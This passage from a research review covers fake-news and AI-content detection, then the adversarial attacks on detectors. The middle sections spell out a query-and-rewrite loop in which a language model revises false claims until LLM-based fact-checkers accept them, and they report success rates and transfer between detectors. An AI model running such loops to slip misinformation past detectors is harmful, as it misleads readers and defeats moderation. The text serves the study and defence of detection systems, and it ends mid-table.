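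The ten detectors caught between 97.9% and 99.9% of ChatGPT's false stories, but only 56.4% to 78.0% of those that people had written. They also rejected many true stories that the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase. The large version of RoBERTa, which had caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's false stories, accepted only 24.2% of these true ones, and the best of the ten accepted 58.0%.

Much of this comes from the training data, in which every machine-written story was false. Su and colleagues compared the texts on features such as punctuation, word length and emotional vocabulary, and found that ChatGPT's false stories differed more from true human-written news than human-written false stories did. Detectors could therefore easily use ChatGPT's style as a sign that a story was false.

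When the researchers added paraphrased true stories to the training data, RoBERTa correctly classified 90.7% of machine-written true stories, and the share of human-written false stories it detected rose from 78.0% to 84.5%. All ten detectors improved on both measures on the GossipCop data. On a much smaller political dataset, one of them became slightly worse at detecting human-written false stories.

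Later results depend on the mix of training data and on what the researchers measure. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, the bias reversed when all the machine-written training stories were true. The results in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) seem at first to contradict the earlier finding. Das and Dodge had three language models paraphrase true and false posts about Covid-19, and all 17 of their detectors did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. The F1 of a detector based on the language model BERT fell from 93.0% to between 87.7% and 92.2%, depending on which model did the paraphrasing.

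Das and Dodge conclude that paraphrased fake news is harder to detect than human-written fake news. Their scores pool true and false posts, so the scores would fall in the same way whether a detector wrongly rejected paraphrased true posts or missed paraphrased false ones. The result is therefore compatible with the bias that Su and colleagues found. On a second dataset, which sorts politicians' statements into six degrees of truth, paraphrasing raised some scores and lowered others. The F1 scores were all below 28%, too low to provide much evidence for either explanation.

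It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examines why language models reject genuine entertainment stories and describes style as a plausible explanation that earlier work had not tested directly. The models' assumptions about the genre could also contribute, which matters for results on GossipCop because it contains celebrity stories.

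In practice, the bias would affect people who have good reasons to use a language model. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of posts about disasters, gives the example of a victim who uses one to translate a message or correct its grammar. A platform that removed every post that looked machine-written could lose such messages and would still let through false rumours written by people.

In a user study, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that labels disclosing the use of AI led people to discount accurate AI-written information as well as fabricated information. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would therefore not be enough to help readers judge accuracy if a platform used it only to attach such labels.

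### Weibo26: generated items that are true

The dataset Weibo26, which *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* introduced in September 2026, gives every item separate labels for truth and origin. It contains 15,154 Chinese image-text pairs from 2024 to 2026, of which 9,473 are true and 5,681 false. Two of its six types are human-made news, true and false. The other four are derived from human-made news, with one half of each pair generated:

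| Starting point | Half that stays | Half that a model makes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True news | Picture | Text that keeps the key facts | True |
| True news | Picture | Text that changes a fact, such as a place, number or outcome | False |
| True news | Text | Picture consistent with the report | True |
| False news | Text | Picture that supports the false story | False |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL wrote the texts, and six image generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion XL, made the pictures. Three reviewers had to agree on every item. When an item was derived from an original, the researchers left out the original so that a detector cannot compare the two. They also kept items about the same event together when they divided the data, so a detector cannot recognise a test story from its training.

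Their own detector, GAHR, first judges the text and picture together. It then looks at details and adds a correction:

z = z_global + γ · z_local

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the details count. The detector learns γ as a function of the item. A large z means that the item is probably false.

Without using the origin labels, GAHR classified items as true or false with 91.0% accuracy and detected 91.4% of the false items. Eight earlier designs, retrained on the same data, reached at most 89.5% accuracy and detected between 68.8% and 81.9% of the false items. These scores are more informative than those on MiRAGeNews, because a detector that rejected all generated content would fail on two of the six types.

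The researchers then trained GAHR to predict origin as well as truth. It judged truth more accurately for all six types, most clearly for the three false ones. Information about origin can thus help a detector as long as the training data also include generated items that are true.

In tests with half of each text-image pair removed, the pictures carried clear traces of their origin but almost no usable information about whether the story was true. Given only the pictures, GAHR judged truth with 64.1% accuracy. A detector that called everything true would score about 62%, if the test portion has the same mix as the whole dataset. A version of GAHR given only the pictures identified whether they were generated with 99.4% accuracy. With only the texts, accuracy was 88.8% on truth and 82.1% on origin.

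The detector GAHR, for example, labelled a true story about thefts of public taps in Japan as false after a language model had rewritten it. It also accepted a false story that a ceramics museum had endorsed a popular tourist spot. That story came with a generated picture that matched the text, and nothing in the wording showed that it was false.

Weibo26 has no pairs in which both the text and the image are generated. If a forger generated both, as in the Port Ellery example, the detector would have no genuine material to compare. The image generators are also older open models, so origin detection might be harder with pictures from the newest ones.

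### Counterfeit notices, screenshots and front pages

Image models that can write legible text pose a different problem, because the picture can contain the whole claim. In June 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on such images in *SYNCRED-BENCH*. They used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 images containing false claims in Chinese or English, 100 in each of six formats: news layouts, official notices, pages from apps and websites, records such as receipts and certificates, charts, and school documents such as exam papers. Many of the images imitate a scan, a fax, a cropped screenshot or a phone photograph of a screen. The team measured false alarms on 450 real images in similar formats.

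The researchers asked 15 multimodal models whether each image was AI-generated, and ran six specialised detectors on the same images. Twenty university students assessed a sample of 200, half of them generated, with five students judging each image.

| Who or what judged | Generated images caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
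| Students, by majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| Average of the 15 multimodal models | 31.2% | 17.1% |

Llama has the highest catch rate in the table only because it labelled most images as generated, including the real ones. When the researchers capped every model's false-alarm rate at 5%, the average catch rate fell to 10.5%. GPT-5.4 evidently did not benefit from coming from the same company as the image generator.

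Claude Opus 4.6 caught 90% of the official notices but 52% of the news layouts. Hive caught 81% of the news layouts. The multimodal models did worst on pictures that imitated a photograph of a screen, catching 18.1% on average, but Hive caught 95.3% of them.

The models' explanations for accepting fakes may help explain why they fail, although such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The models cited the orderly layout or template in 66.1% of cases and the familiar look of an app or screenshot in 61.1%. They treated these features as evidence of authenticity, even though the generator had imitated them. Yang and colleagues also found that defects such as blur or a missing edge, which look suspicious in a clean image, can seem normal when the image shows signs of handling, as in a photograph of a screen.

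The benchmark treats every generated image as untrustworthy, so it measures whether models can tell generated images from real ones. A model that accepted a real screenshot of a false post would be marked correct. All the fakes come from a single generator, and the tested models date from spring 2026 or earlier. The scores show that a generally strong model could still be poor at this task, but not how the models of December 2026 would do.

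### The models of late 2026

General-purpose models have become much better at recognising generated text since MiRAGeNews. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (1 December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked such models whether a human or an AI had written a text, without giving them web access or examples. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, identified the origin of the prose with 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

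On a larger set of more than 36,000 documents, including news, Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents, and Pangram flagged none.

The models had more trouble with human texts that a language model had rewritten or polished. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI involvement in 81.2% of these. Some had changed very little, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag them. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. Each model flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram considered human-written. Nobody had verified who wrote these articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

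Kim and colleagues gave 19 models the same portraits that their human participants had judged. None of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 clearly beat people in their twenties. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-made. When the researchers repeated the test with different example pictures, about a quarter of the answers across all 19 models changed at least once. Claude Fable 5's answers were the most stable.

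The models' stated reasons were again a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. They often described skin as too smooth, both when they correctly identified an AI portrait and when they mistook a real photograph for one. The portraits had been online since August 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

Deciding whether a picture shows something true is harder. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can tell if the facts support what an image shows when it has no caption. A generated picture of a real event counts as supported, but one that gets a person, place or relationship wrong does not. The table shows how models did on the 1,527 test images without searching for evidence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns.

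| Model | Supported images accepted | Unsupported images rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.6% | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.6% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.7% | 96.5% | 62.6% |

The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which may do better. It also used different images from the portrait study, so the gap between the scores does not measure exactly how much harder it is to judge whether something is true than whether AI generated it.

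Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted nearly every document, real or generated, in the test with counterfeit documents, but in this test it rejected most of the images that showed something true. Anyone who wants to use such a model on news would therefore have to measure its false alarm rate on the same kind of material and with the same question, since a low rate on one task does not imply a low rate on another.

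## How can a forger learn from a detector's answers?

In the tests described above, each detector judged a fixed set of items. An adaptive attacker instead submits a story, looks at the detector's answer and rewrites the story in response. Most research on this concerns text alone. In the strictest test so far, attackers with ten attempts per claim succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against modern detectors that search for evidence, although some of the rewritten claims may not mean quite the same as the originals.

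### The loop

A program working for the forger repeats four steps:

1. It writes several variants of the current story.
2. It discards any variant that has become true or has drifted away from what the forger wants to claim.
3. It submits the remaining variants to the detector.
4. It keeps the one that did best and revises it in light of the detector's answer.

If C_t is the set of variants in round t and g(x) is the detector's estimate of how plausible a story x is, the next round starts from

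x_{t+1} = the x in C_t with the highest g(x), among those that are still false

The loop ends when the detector accepts the story or the forger runs out of attempts. Without the second step, the program could get the story accepted by making it more accurate. If the Port Ellery report changes from "the bridge has collapsed" to "the bridge has closed for resurfacing", the detector is right to accept it.

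Some studies keep the claim constant and vary only the wording, as a forger would if they needed readers to believe that a bridge had collapsed. Others start from a true story and let the program search for any falsehood that gets past the detector. The second approach gives the forger more freedom, so success rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

The method predates current language models. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), crowd workers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would label as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages and repeated the process over three rounds. Language models can now do the workers' part. *RADAR* (2026) and *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (2025) use this kind of repeated attack and retraining to train fake news detectors.

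### Verdicts, scores and explanations

A forger can make faster progress when the detector returns scores rather than only verdicts. Suppose a detector flags any story with a probability of falsehood above 0.5, and three versions of the Port Ellery report get 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. A forger who sees only verdicts learns that all three failed, while one who sees the scores also knows to continue from the third version.

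Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAMOUFLAGE* that scores also let an attacker measure how much each changed word moves the detector towards the other verdict.

A forger can learn what to change from a detector's written explanation. If the detector rejects the report because the quoted engineer never worked for the council, the forger can remove the engineer and leave the rest alone.

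### Six rounds against GPT-4o

*Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) tested a loop in which the forger learns from a detector's explanations. The study used 431 NBC News stories published between 1 and 13 March 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. In each round, GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each story with believable factual errors, then checked that each version contradicted the original. A limit on editing kept most of the original wording.

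The detector, also GPT-4o, received five related articles from an archive of 811,000 news articles from the same month, none of them from NBC. It rated each candidate's plausibility from 1 to 10 and explained what seemed wrong with the most plausible one. The rewriting model used this explanation in the next round, and the process ran for six rounds. The researchers then read every pair and removed 29 rewrites that did not contradict the original, which left 402 true stories and 402 false ones.

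The table shows the ROC-AUC, in percent, for five models tested on the false stories from the first and last rounds, with the archive, with Google search and with no retrieval. Guessing gives 50.

| Detector | No retrieval | News archive | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.5 → 48.8 | 82.4 → 64.9 | 93.1 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.5 → 54.0 | 81.3 → 67.4 | 93.3 → 86.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.6 → 51.6 | 74.9 → 62.8 | 82.6 → 73.7 |
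| Gemini Flash | 57.0 → 50.7 | 76.1 → 62.4 | 84.1 → 76.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7 → 50.3 | 69.3 → 57.6 | 78.2 → 69.3 |

An ROC-AUC of 64.9 means GPT-4o would rate a random false story as more plausible than a random true one about 35% of the time. The rewriting model received feedback only from GPT-4o with the archive, but the other detectors also got worse, so a forger can practise on one detector and fool another.

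Better evidence affected detection more than six rounds of rewriting did. GPT-4o did better with Google on the last-round stories (86.1) than with the archive on the first-round ones (82.4). Without retrieval, every detector was close to guessing from the start, since none could have known about the events. Asking GPT-4o to reason before scoring raised its ROC-AUC with Google from 84.7 to 86.2 in a smaller-scale comparison, but did not help without retrieval.

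The researchers did much better than the detectors. Using Google, they fact-checked 100 shuffled, unlabeled items from the last round and were right 99% of the time. This figure is accuracy, not ROC-AUC, but no detector with an ROC-AUC of 86.1 could reach 99% accuracy on an even mix of true and false stories. The evidence was therefore available online, but the detectors failed to find it or use it properly. The result may not extend to wholly invented events like the Port Ellery collapse, because each false story in this test had a true original that a careful reader could find.

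In one example, NBC had reported a low turnout in Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over the death of Mahsa Amini and compulsory hijab laws. In the first round, GPT-4o moved the election to Saudi Arabia. The detector flagged that Saudi Arabia does not elect a parliament and gave the story 2.06 out of 10. By the third round, the story was set in Iran again but attributed the protests to fuel prices, and it scored 3.52. The fifth version attributed them to local council policies and a building collapse in the city of Abadan, and moved the vote from Friday to Saturday. The detector identified both discrepancies in its explanation but gave them too little weight, scoring the story 9.17, close to the average of 9.3 for true stories.

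Chen and colleagues also varied the feedback. The table shows GPT-4o's ROC-AUC with the news archive after one and two rounds. A lower figure means the feedback helped the forger more.

| Feedback to the rewriting model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from a detector with retrieval | 82.4 | 76.9 |
| Explanation from a detector without retrieval | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| Only scores, from a detector with retrieval | 86.1 | 82.0 |
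| Only scores, from a detector without retrieval | 84.9 | 81.1 |

With about 400 stories of each kind, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Explanations based on retrieved evidence had a larger advantage, which grew with further rounds. By the sixth round, they had reduced the ROC-AUC to 64.9, compared with 71.4 for explanations without retrieval. A forger can therefore learn more from a detector that supports its explanations with retrieved evidence. The study did not test feedback that gave only the verdict.

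GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer detectors may assess evidence more carefully, but forgers can also use newer models, so the figures are a poor guide to how detectors would perform against forgers in late 2026.

### Why old benchmarks became easier

Chen and colleagues built their own stories because they had found problems with the usual test material, claims rated by fact-checking sites. They collected 9,244 claims from PolitiFact, dated June 2015 to August 2024, and 3,212 from Snopes, dated January 2016 to October 2024, then had language models judge the claims without retrieval.

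GPT-4o was nearly perfect on older Snopes claims, probably because its training data included them or the articles debunking them. It did worse on claims from around its training cutoff and later. Access to Google search largely restored its performance, but a search for a well-known false claim can return the fact-check itself, so the detector may only have to copy the verdict.

The trend was the opposite on PolitiFact, where detectors without retrieval did better on recent claims than on old ones, even on claims made after their training data ended. Because the same model judged claims from every year, the improvement must come from the claims. RoBERTa, a much smaller model with far less world knowledge, showed the same trend after training on the data. The trend also persisted when the researchers removed the speaker and the date or paraphrased the claims.

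GPT-4o's scores for true claims stayed about the same over the years, while its scores for false ones fell. The researchers read some of the false claims and found that earlier ones often exaggerated something real, so checking them required public records or legislative history. Recent ones were more often sensational, with little factual basis. A detector could reject many of these on tone and common sense.

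A high score on recent PolitiFact claims does not show that a detector can check facts. Nor does a rising score show that detectors are improving, because the site's editors choose which claims to check, and their choices can change how hard the test is. The test also leaves out false stories that a forger has revised until they no longer sound sensational.

The 402 false stories will also become less useful as a test over time. Models trained since March 2024 may have coverage of the events in their training data, and the stories are public. The released code can repeat the process with fresh news, which would test current models better than the original set.

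### How many attempts a forger needs

Chen and colleagues did not limit how often the program could query the detector, but a platform can. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) point out that earlier attacks, which replaced one word at a time, sometimes needed several thousand queries to disguise a single text. A platform would block an account long before it made that many. Estimates of how many posts social media sites allow per day range from 10 to 100, so the researchers gave their attacker 50 attempts per text.

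Their method, TREPAT, has a language model rephrase short fragments of the text and splits each rephrasing into small changes. It then combines the changes step by step, keeping the five versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in its original verdict. A simpler variant submits the rephrasings whole. The researchers tested both on four text classifiers: an older neural network (BiLSTM), BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They compared the results with those of BERT-ATTACK, which replaces single words.

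The table shows how often each attack changed the classifier's verdict. The ranges cover the four classifiers.

| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in single sentences | 24 words | 35–48% | 39–55% | 56–75% |
| Claims with evidence attached | 41 words | 31–33% | 33–58% | 55–79% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 320 words | 5–7% | 14–21% | 17–29% |
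| Hyperpartisan news articles | 709 words | 0% | 13–21% | 23–43% |

Long texts were much harder to disguise within 50 attempts. BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it used up its attempts finding out which words mattered. The larger, newer classifiers were not consistently more robust. Rephrasing whole sentences changed the larger Gemma model's verdict on 75% of propaganda sentences, compared with 56% for BERT.

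Only the second task tests whether a claim is true, and its figures probably overstate what a forger could do. The classifier received the claim and the evidence as one text, and TREPAT could rewrite both, but a forger usually cannot edit the encyclopaedia that a detector consults. In one example, the claim was that the quarterback Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers. TREPAT did not change the claim but removed the team's name from the evidence.

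TREPAT also needs the classifier's score, which a platform would not normally show. Przybyła and colleagues chose this so that companies could use the method to test their own systems but outsiders could not easily use it against them.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker saw only the detector's verdicts and had ten attempts per claim. One GPT-4o model rewrote the claim. After each failure, a second GPT-4o model reviewed the previous attempts and changed the first model's instructions. The researchers used 500 political statements that PolitiFact had rated, most of them false, and tried to reverse the verdict in either direction.

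The attack targeted four systems. Verifact, ICL and the commercial service Perplexity are modern systems that search the web, while ClaimBuster is an older one that looks for matching words. In the table, "no revision" means the attacker had ten attempts but never changed its instructions.

| System | Accuracy before the attack | Success, no revision | Success, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
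| ICL | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

ClaimBuster often failed to find a match for a reworded claim and answered that it had too little information. The researchers counted this as an error, so the 97.0% does not mean that ClaimBuster accepted nearly every false claim. *CAMOUFLAGE*, an earlier account of the same experiment, reports a headline success rate of 46.92%, an average that includes ClaimBuster. The average for the three modern systems is about 30%.

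Most of the success came from rewording the claim and trying again. Learning from the verdicts added 4 to 10 percentage points to the success rate against the modern systems. Even the attacker that never revised its instructions used the verdicts to stop as soon as a version succeeded, much as a forger might generate ten pictures and keep the one that turns out well.

The attack achieved 60% to 75% of its final success within four attempts. If every attempt on every claim had the same chance of success, that share would be about 45% for the modern systems. Evidently, some claims are easier to disguise than others, and the attack succeeds on them early. The researchers estimate that going beyond ten attempts would add less than two percentage points. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a study of content moderation rather than news, found the same pattern of rapid early gains followed by a plateau.

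A limit of 50 posts a day would therefore do little against this kind of rewriting. A limit of three or four attempts at the same story might help more, but the platform would have to recognise when differently worded posts, possibly from different accounts, tell the same story. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examined a defence that looks for series of similar queries. Attackers could evade it by submitting harmless items in between, but this took time and extra queries and gave the defender longer to respond.

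### Whether the rewritten claim is still false

An attack can succeed simply because rewriting weakened the story's claim. If "the bridge has collapsed" becomes "the bridge has reportedly suffered damage", a detector that stops flagging the story may be responding correctly to the weaker claim.

In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite 1,642 claims, about half of them true, to mislead a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. When every round of rewriting included a check that the meaning had not changed, 42.1% of the claims got the opposite verdict, and 36.6% did so while also meeting the study's final criteria for keeping the same meaning. Without that check, the verdict changed for 43.3%, but only 23.1% of all claims also met the final criteria, so almost half of the apparent successes were invalid. The final figures include human review of borderline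 cases.

The results of Bethany and colleagues are more open to this objection. Their successful rewrites often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which the originals lacked. It can be true that something reportedly happened even if it did not happen. Every rewrite had to pass automatic checks of its meaning, one of which used GPT-4o, the model that had written it. People had helped set the thresholds for two of these checks on a separate sample, but nobody reviewed the final rewrites. The true success rates could be well below 20% to 40%.

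The researchers also tested a defence in which GPT-4o restated each claim in plain language and removed ambiguous qualifiers before the system judged it. The attack's success rate fell from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact, from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL and from 20.0% to 10.4% against Perplexity. Complicated wording and hedging seem to account for much of the effect. However, removing "reportedly" can change a claim's meaning, and an attacker who knew about the simplifier might find other ways to mislead the system.

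Two linguists compared TREPAT's rewrites with those of the best competing method. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This shows that TREPAT distorts texts less than its competitors do, but it doesn't measure how often the meaning survives. By an automatic measure of similarity, the whole rephrasings of propaganda sentences were much less similar to the originals than the versions with small changes were, so the higher success rates in that column partly reflect bigger changes in meaning.

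Chen and colleagues have the best evidence that their stories remained false, since they read all of them. In a comparison of 100 pairs from the first and last rounds, about 7% of the rewrites failed in each round. The falsehoods may still have become less important. One last-round story about the crisis in Haiti put the country's leader in the Dominican Republic instead of Puerto Rico, and other stories merely changed a letter in someone's name. If a loop can use any falsehood, it will tend to produce ones about details that few sources mention. These are useful for testing how well a detector checks details, but misspelling the mayor's name would not help a forger who wants people to avoid the Port Ellery bridge.

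### What a real forger can see

Someone who posts a false story on a social network usually doesn't get a score or an explanation. The post may stay up, disappear or reach fewer people, and the forger may not learn whether an automatic detector, a moderator or a reader's complaint was responsible. In the experiments, the forger gets an immediate and reliable answer to every attempt, so the results probably overstate how fast a forger could learn from a platform.

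Other systems reveal more. Anyone can ask a chatbot with web search whether a story is true and read its reasons. Chen and colleagues point out that human fact-checkers also publish explanations, but usually after a story has spread, so these help a forger more with the next story.

A forger can also practise on a different detector from the one they want to fool. Ou and colleagues refined their claims against GPT-4o with web search, then submitted the results to three other fact-checking systems. The attack succeeded on 36.6% of claims against GPT-4o and less often against the others: 19.5% against HiSS, 18.8% against LEMMA and 31.4% against DEFAME, whose accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. Simple tricks such as swapping letters or using lookalike characters succeeded on 4% to 12%. Because the forger needs no feedback from the target systems, limiting queries to them does not protect against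 this attack.

### Images and image-text pairs

All these attacks changed only text, even though DEFAME can also check pictures. For pictures, researchers have mostly examined whether an attacker can hide signs of a picture's origin or disturb a classifier with small changes to the pixels.

*Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) attacked five detectors of fake news in image-text pairs. Invisible changes to the images reduced accuracy by up to 60%, while changes to the text had little effect. The forger's claim and the visible content of the picture stayed the same, so the study tested how sensitive the detectors were to pixel changes, not how well they could judge a better-made story. The detectors also predate today's vision-language models.

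*TIGA* (2026) uses a detector's answers during image generation to adjust the path that a diffusion model takes from noise to a finished picture. Stand-in detectors provide a direction for the adjustment, and the target detector's responses to paired test changes refine it. The attacker does not need to start from an existing picture or retrain the generator. TIGA targets detectors of AI-made images, so it succeeds when a picture passes as a photograph, whether or not the story it illustrates is true.

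An attacker can also fool image detectors without feedback from them. In *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), a language model agent collected advice on image processing from the web and turned it into tools that run on an ordinary processor. The researchers applied the tools to pictures from five generators and tested six detectors on the results. Most of the tools had little effect, but every detector was vulnerable to at least one. A forger who cannot query a detector could still try several common edits and hope that one works.

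None of these studies runs the full loop on an image-text pair and checks in every round that the pair still makes a false claim. A forger would have more options with a pair than with text alone. If a detector flagged a picture of the Port Ellery bridge for showing four piers when the real bridge has three, the forger could redraw the picture, crop it or change the caption to name another bridge. Each change could also introduce a new mismatch, so we can't infer from the success rates for text whether pairs would be easier or harder to disguise.

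## Does training on altered examples make a detector harder to fool?

Developers can train a detector on stories they have altered themselves, before a forger makes similar changes. This usually protects the detector against alterations like those in its training data, and sometimes against related ones. But it can fail badly, as when one detector trained to ignore writing style rejected almost every true celebrity story after a language model had made the wording neutral. Most of the evidence concerns text alone, and in the studies of rewording, no attacker revised a story after the retrained detector had rejected it.

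### Training on several versions of a story

Many false stories are sensational and many true ones are sober, so a detector can learn to judge tone instead of content. A forger can then have a language model rewrite the Port Ellery report in the style of a national broadcaster. The new version still contains the false claim that the bridge collapsed, but its tone no longer indicates that the story is false.

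*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested this on text, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite false stories in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, a US tabloid. The stories came from PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN, a dataset of reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

Their defence, SheepDog, adds two rewrites of every training story, one in a sober tone and one in an emotional or sensational tone. If p is the detector's prediction for the original, and p_R and p_F are its predictions for the sober and sensational versions, the style loss is

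L_style = ½ [KL(p_R, p) + KL(p_F, p)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. If the detector gives the original Port Ellery report a 90% chance of being false but gives the sober version only 40%, training adjusts the detector to bring the two predictions closer.

A detector could reduce this loss to zero by giving every story the same score, so the full objective has two more terms:

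L = L_style + L_news + L_attr

L_news is the usual penalty for wrong verdicts. L_attr trains the detector to predict why a story is false, choosing from four reasons such as a lack of credible sources. GPT-3.5 supplied the reasons for the false training stories.

SheepDog uses the language model RoBERTa, so a comparison with ordinary RoBERTa shows what the extra training adds. The table gives F1 scores averaged over true and false stories.

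| Dataset | RoBERTa, original stories | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original stories | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4% | 76.2% | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| GossipCop | 74.1% | 71.0% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| LUN | 82.1% | 52.5% | 93.0% | 85.6% |

SheepDog did better on restyled stories without losing accuracy on the originals. Nearly all of the benefit came from the rewrites. Its F1 on restyled LUN stories was 53.3% without them and 84.8% without the four reasons. The PolitiFact test contained only 90 stories, so the gain of about five points there amounts to four or five stories.

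The attacks partly resembled the rewrites used to train SheepDog. The training rewrites imitated general tones and the attacks imitated named publishers, but a sober tone is close to CNN's style and a sensational one to a tabloid's. SheepDog's results also depended on which tones were used in training. On LUN, versions trained with sensational rewrites scored about 86% under attack, compared with about 77% for those trained with emotional ones.

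GPT-3.5 generated both the training rewrites and the attacks, so SheepDog might have adapted to that model's style. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another version on rewrites by Llama 2. Against the GPT-3.5 attacks, this version scored 80.8% on PolitiFact, 74.0% on GossipCop and 81.9% on LUN, so adapting to GPT-3.5's style explains only a small part of the protection.

These scores measure a forger's success only indirectly. A forger restyles false stories, but the test also rewrote true stories as tabloid copy, and RoBERTa lost points whenever it rejected one of those. Rewriting can also change what a story claims. GPT-3.5 judged that the main claims of the original and its sober version supported each other in only 86% to 89% of cases. In one published example, the sober version added "allegedly" to an accusation.

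### Searching for the most confusing rewrites

SheepDog's tones are fixed in advance, and a detector may memorise them. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, proposed AdStyle, which looks for new rewriting instructions as the detector improves. Each of its ten rounds has four steps:

1. A language model receives earlier instructions, along with scores for how well the detector coped with each, and proposes 30 new ones.
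2. The program tries each instruction on 30 training stories and measures the detector's ROC-AUC on the results.
3. It selects three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.
4. The language model applies these three to the whole training set, and the detector trains on the originals and the rewrites together.

The measure of confusion in the third step is

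a = 1 − 1.8 · |AUC − 0.5|

This equals 1 when the detector is guessing, 0.28 when its AUC is 0.9, and 0.1 when it ranks every pair of true and false stories correctly or every pair the wrong way round. Park and colleagues avoid such reversals because they suspect that a rewrite that causes one has changed the content as well as the style.

The search produced some odd instructions, including ones for macabre, cryptic and apocalyptic tones. A forger who wants to be believed would not choose these tones, but they expose the detector to a wider range of writing.

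On unaltered PolitiFact stories, AdStyle had an ROC-AUC of 94.6, compared with 93.6 for an ordinary detector. The table shows the results, in percent, on altered versions of the same stories.

| Alteration | Ordinary detector | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of four publishers, by GPT-3.5 | 85.5 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Style of four publishers, by Gemini Pro | 83.1 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 88.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
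| Summarised | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| Modelled on a real CNN article | 89.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| Paraphrased by a model trained to mislead | 83.1 | 90.0 | 92.1 |

AdStyle trained on tones suggested by GPT-3.5, so most of these alterations differ from its training examples in the instruction, the rewriting model or both. It kept most of its accuracy on all of them, which is better evidence of general protection than SheepDog's original test. However, none of the attacks could revise a story after the detector rejected it, so the results do not show how AdStyle would withstand the kind of feedback loop that gradually weakened GPT-4o's detection over six rounds.

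Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the language model the earlier scores. When the researchers withheld them, the average ROC-AUC against the four GPT-3.5 publisher styles fell from 94.0 to 88.3. When they kept the scores but picked three of the proposed instructions at random, the average fell only to 93.0, a one-point drop that could be due to chance in a test of about 155 stories.

AdStyle helped most when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact data, its ROC-AUC under attack was 78.3, compared with 65.3 for SheepDog and 61.1 for the ordinary detector. With all the GossipCop data, the three scores were much closer, at 87.2, 86.7 and 84.5 respectively.

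### Changing the emotional tone

A forger can also make a story more positive, negative or neutral. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model change the tone of news texts and told it to keep the facts. Their first test made true stories negative and false ones positive. The table shows the effect on F1.

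| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, altered | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
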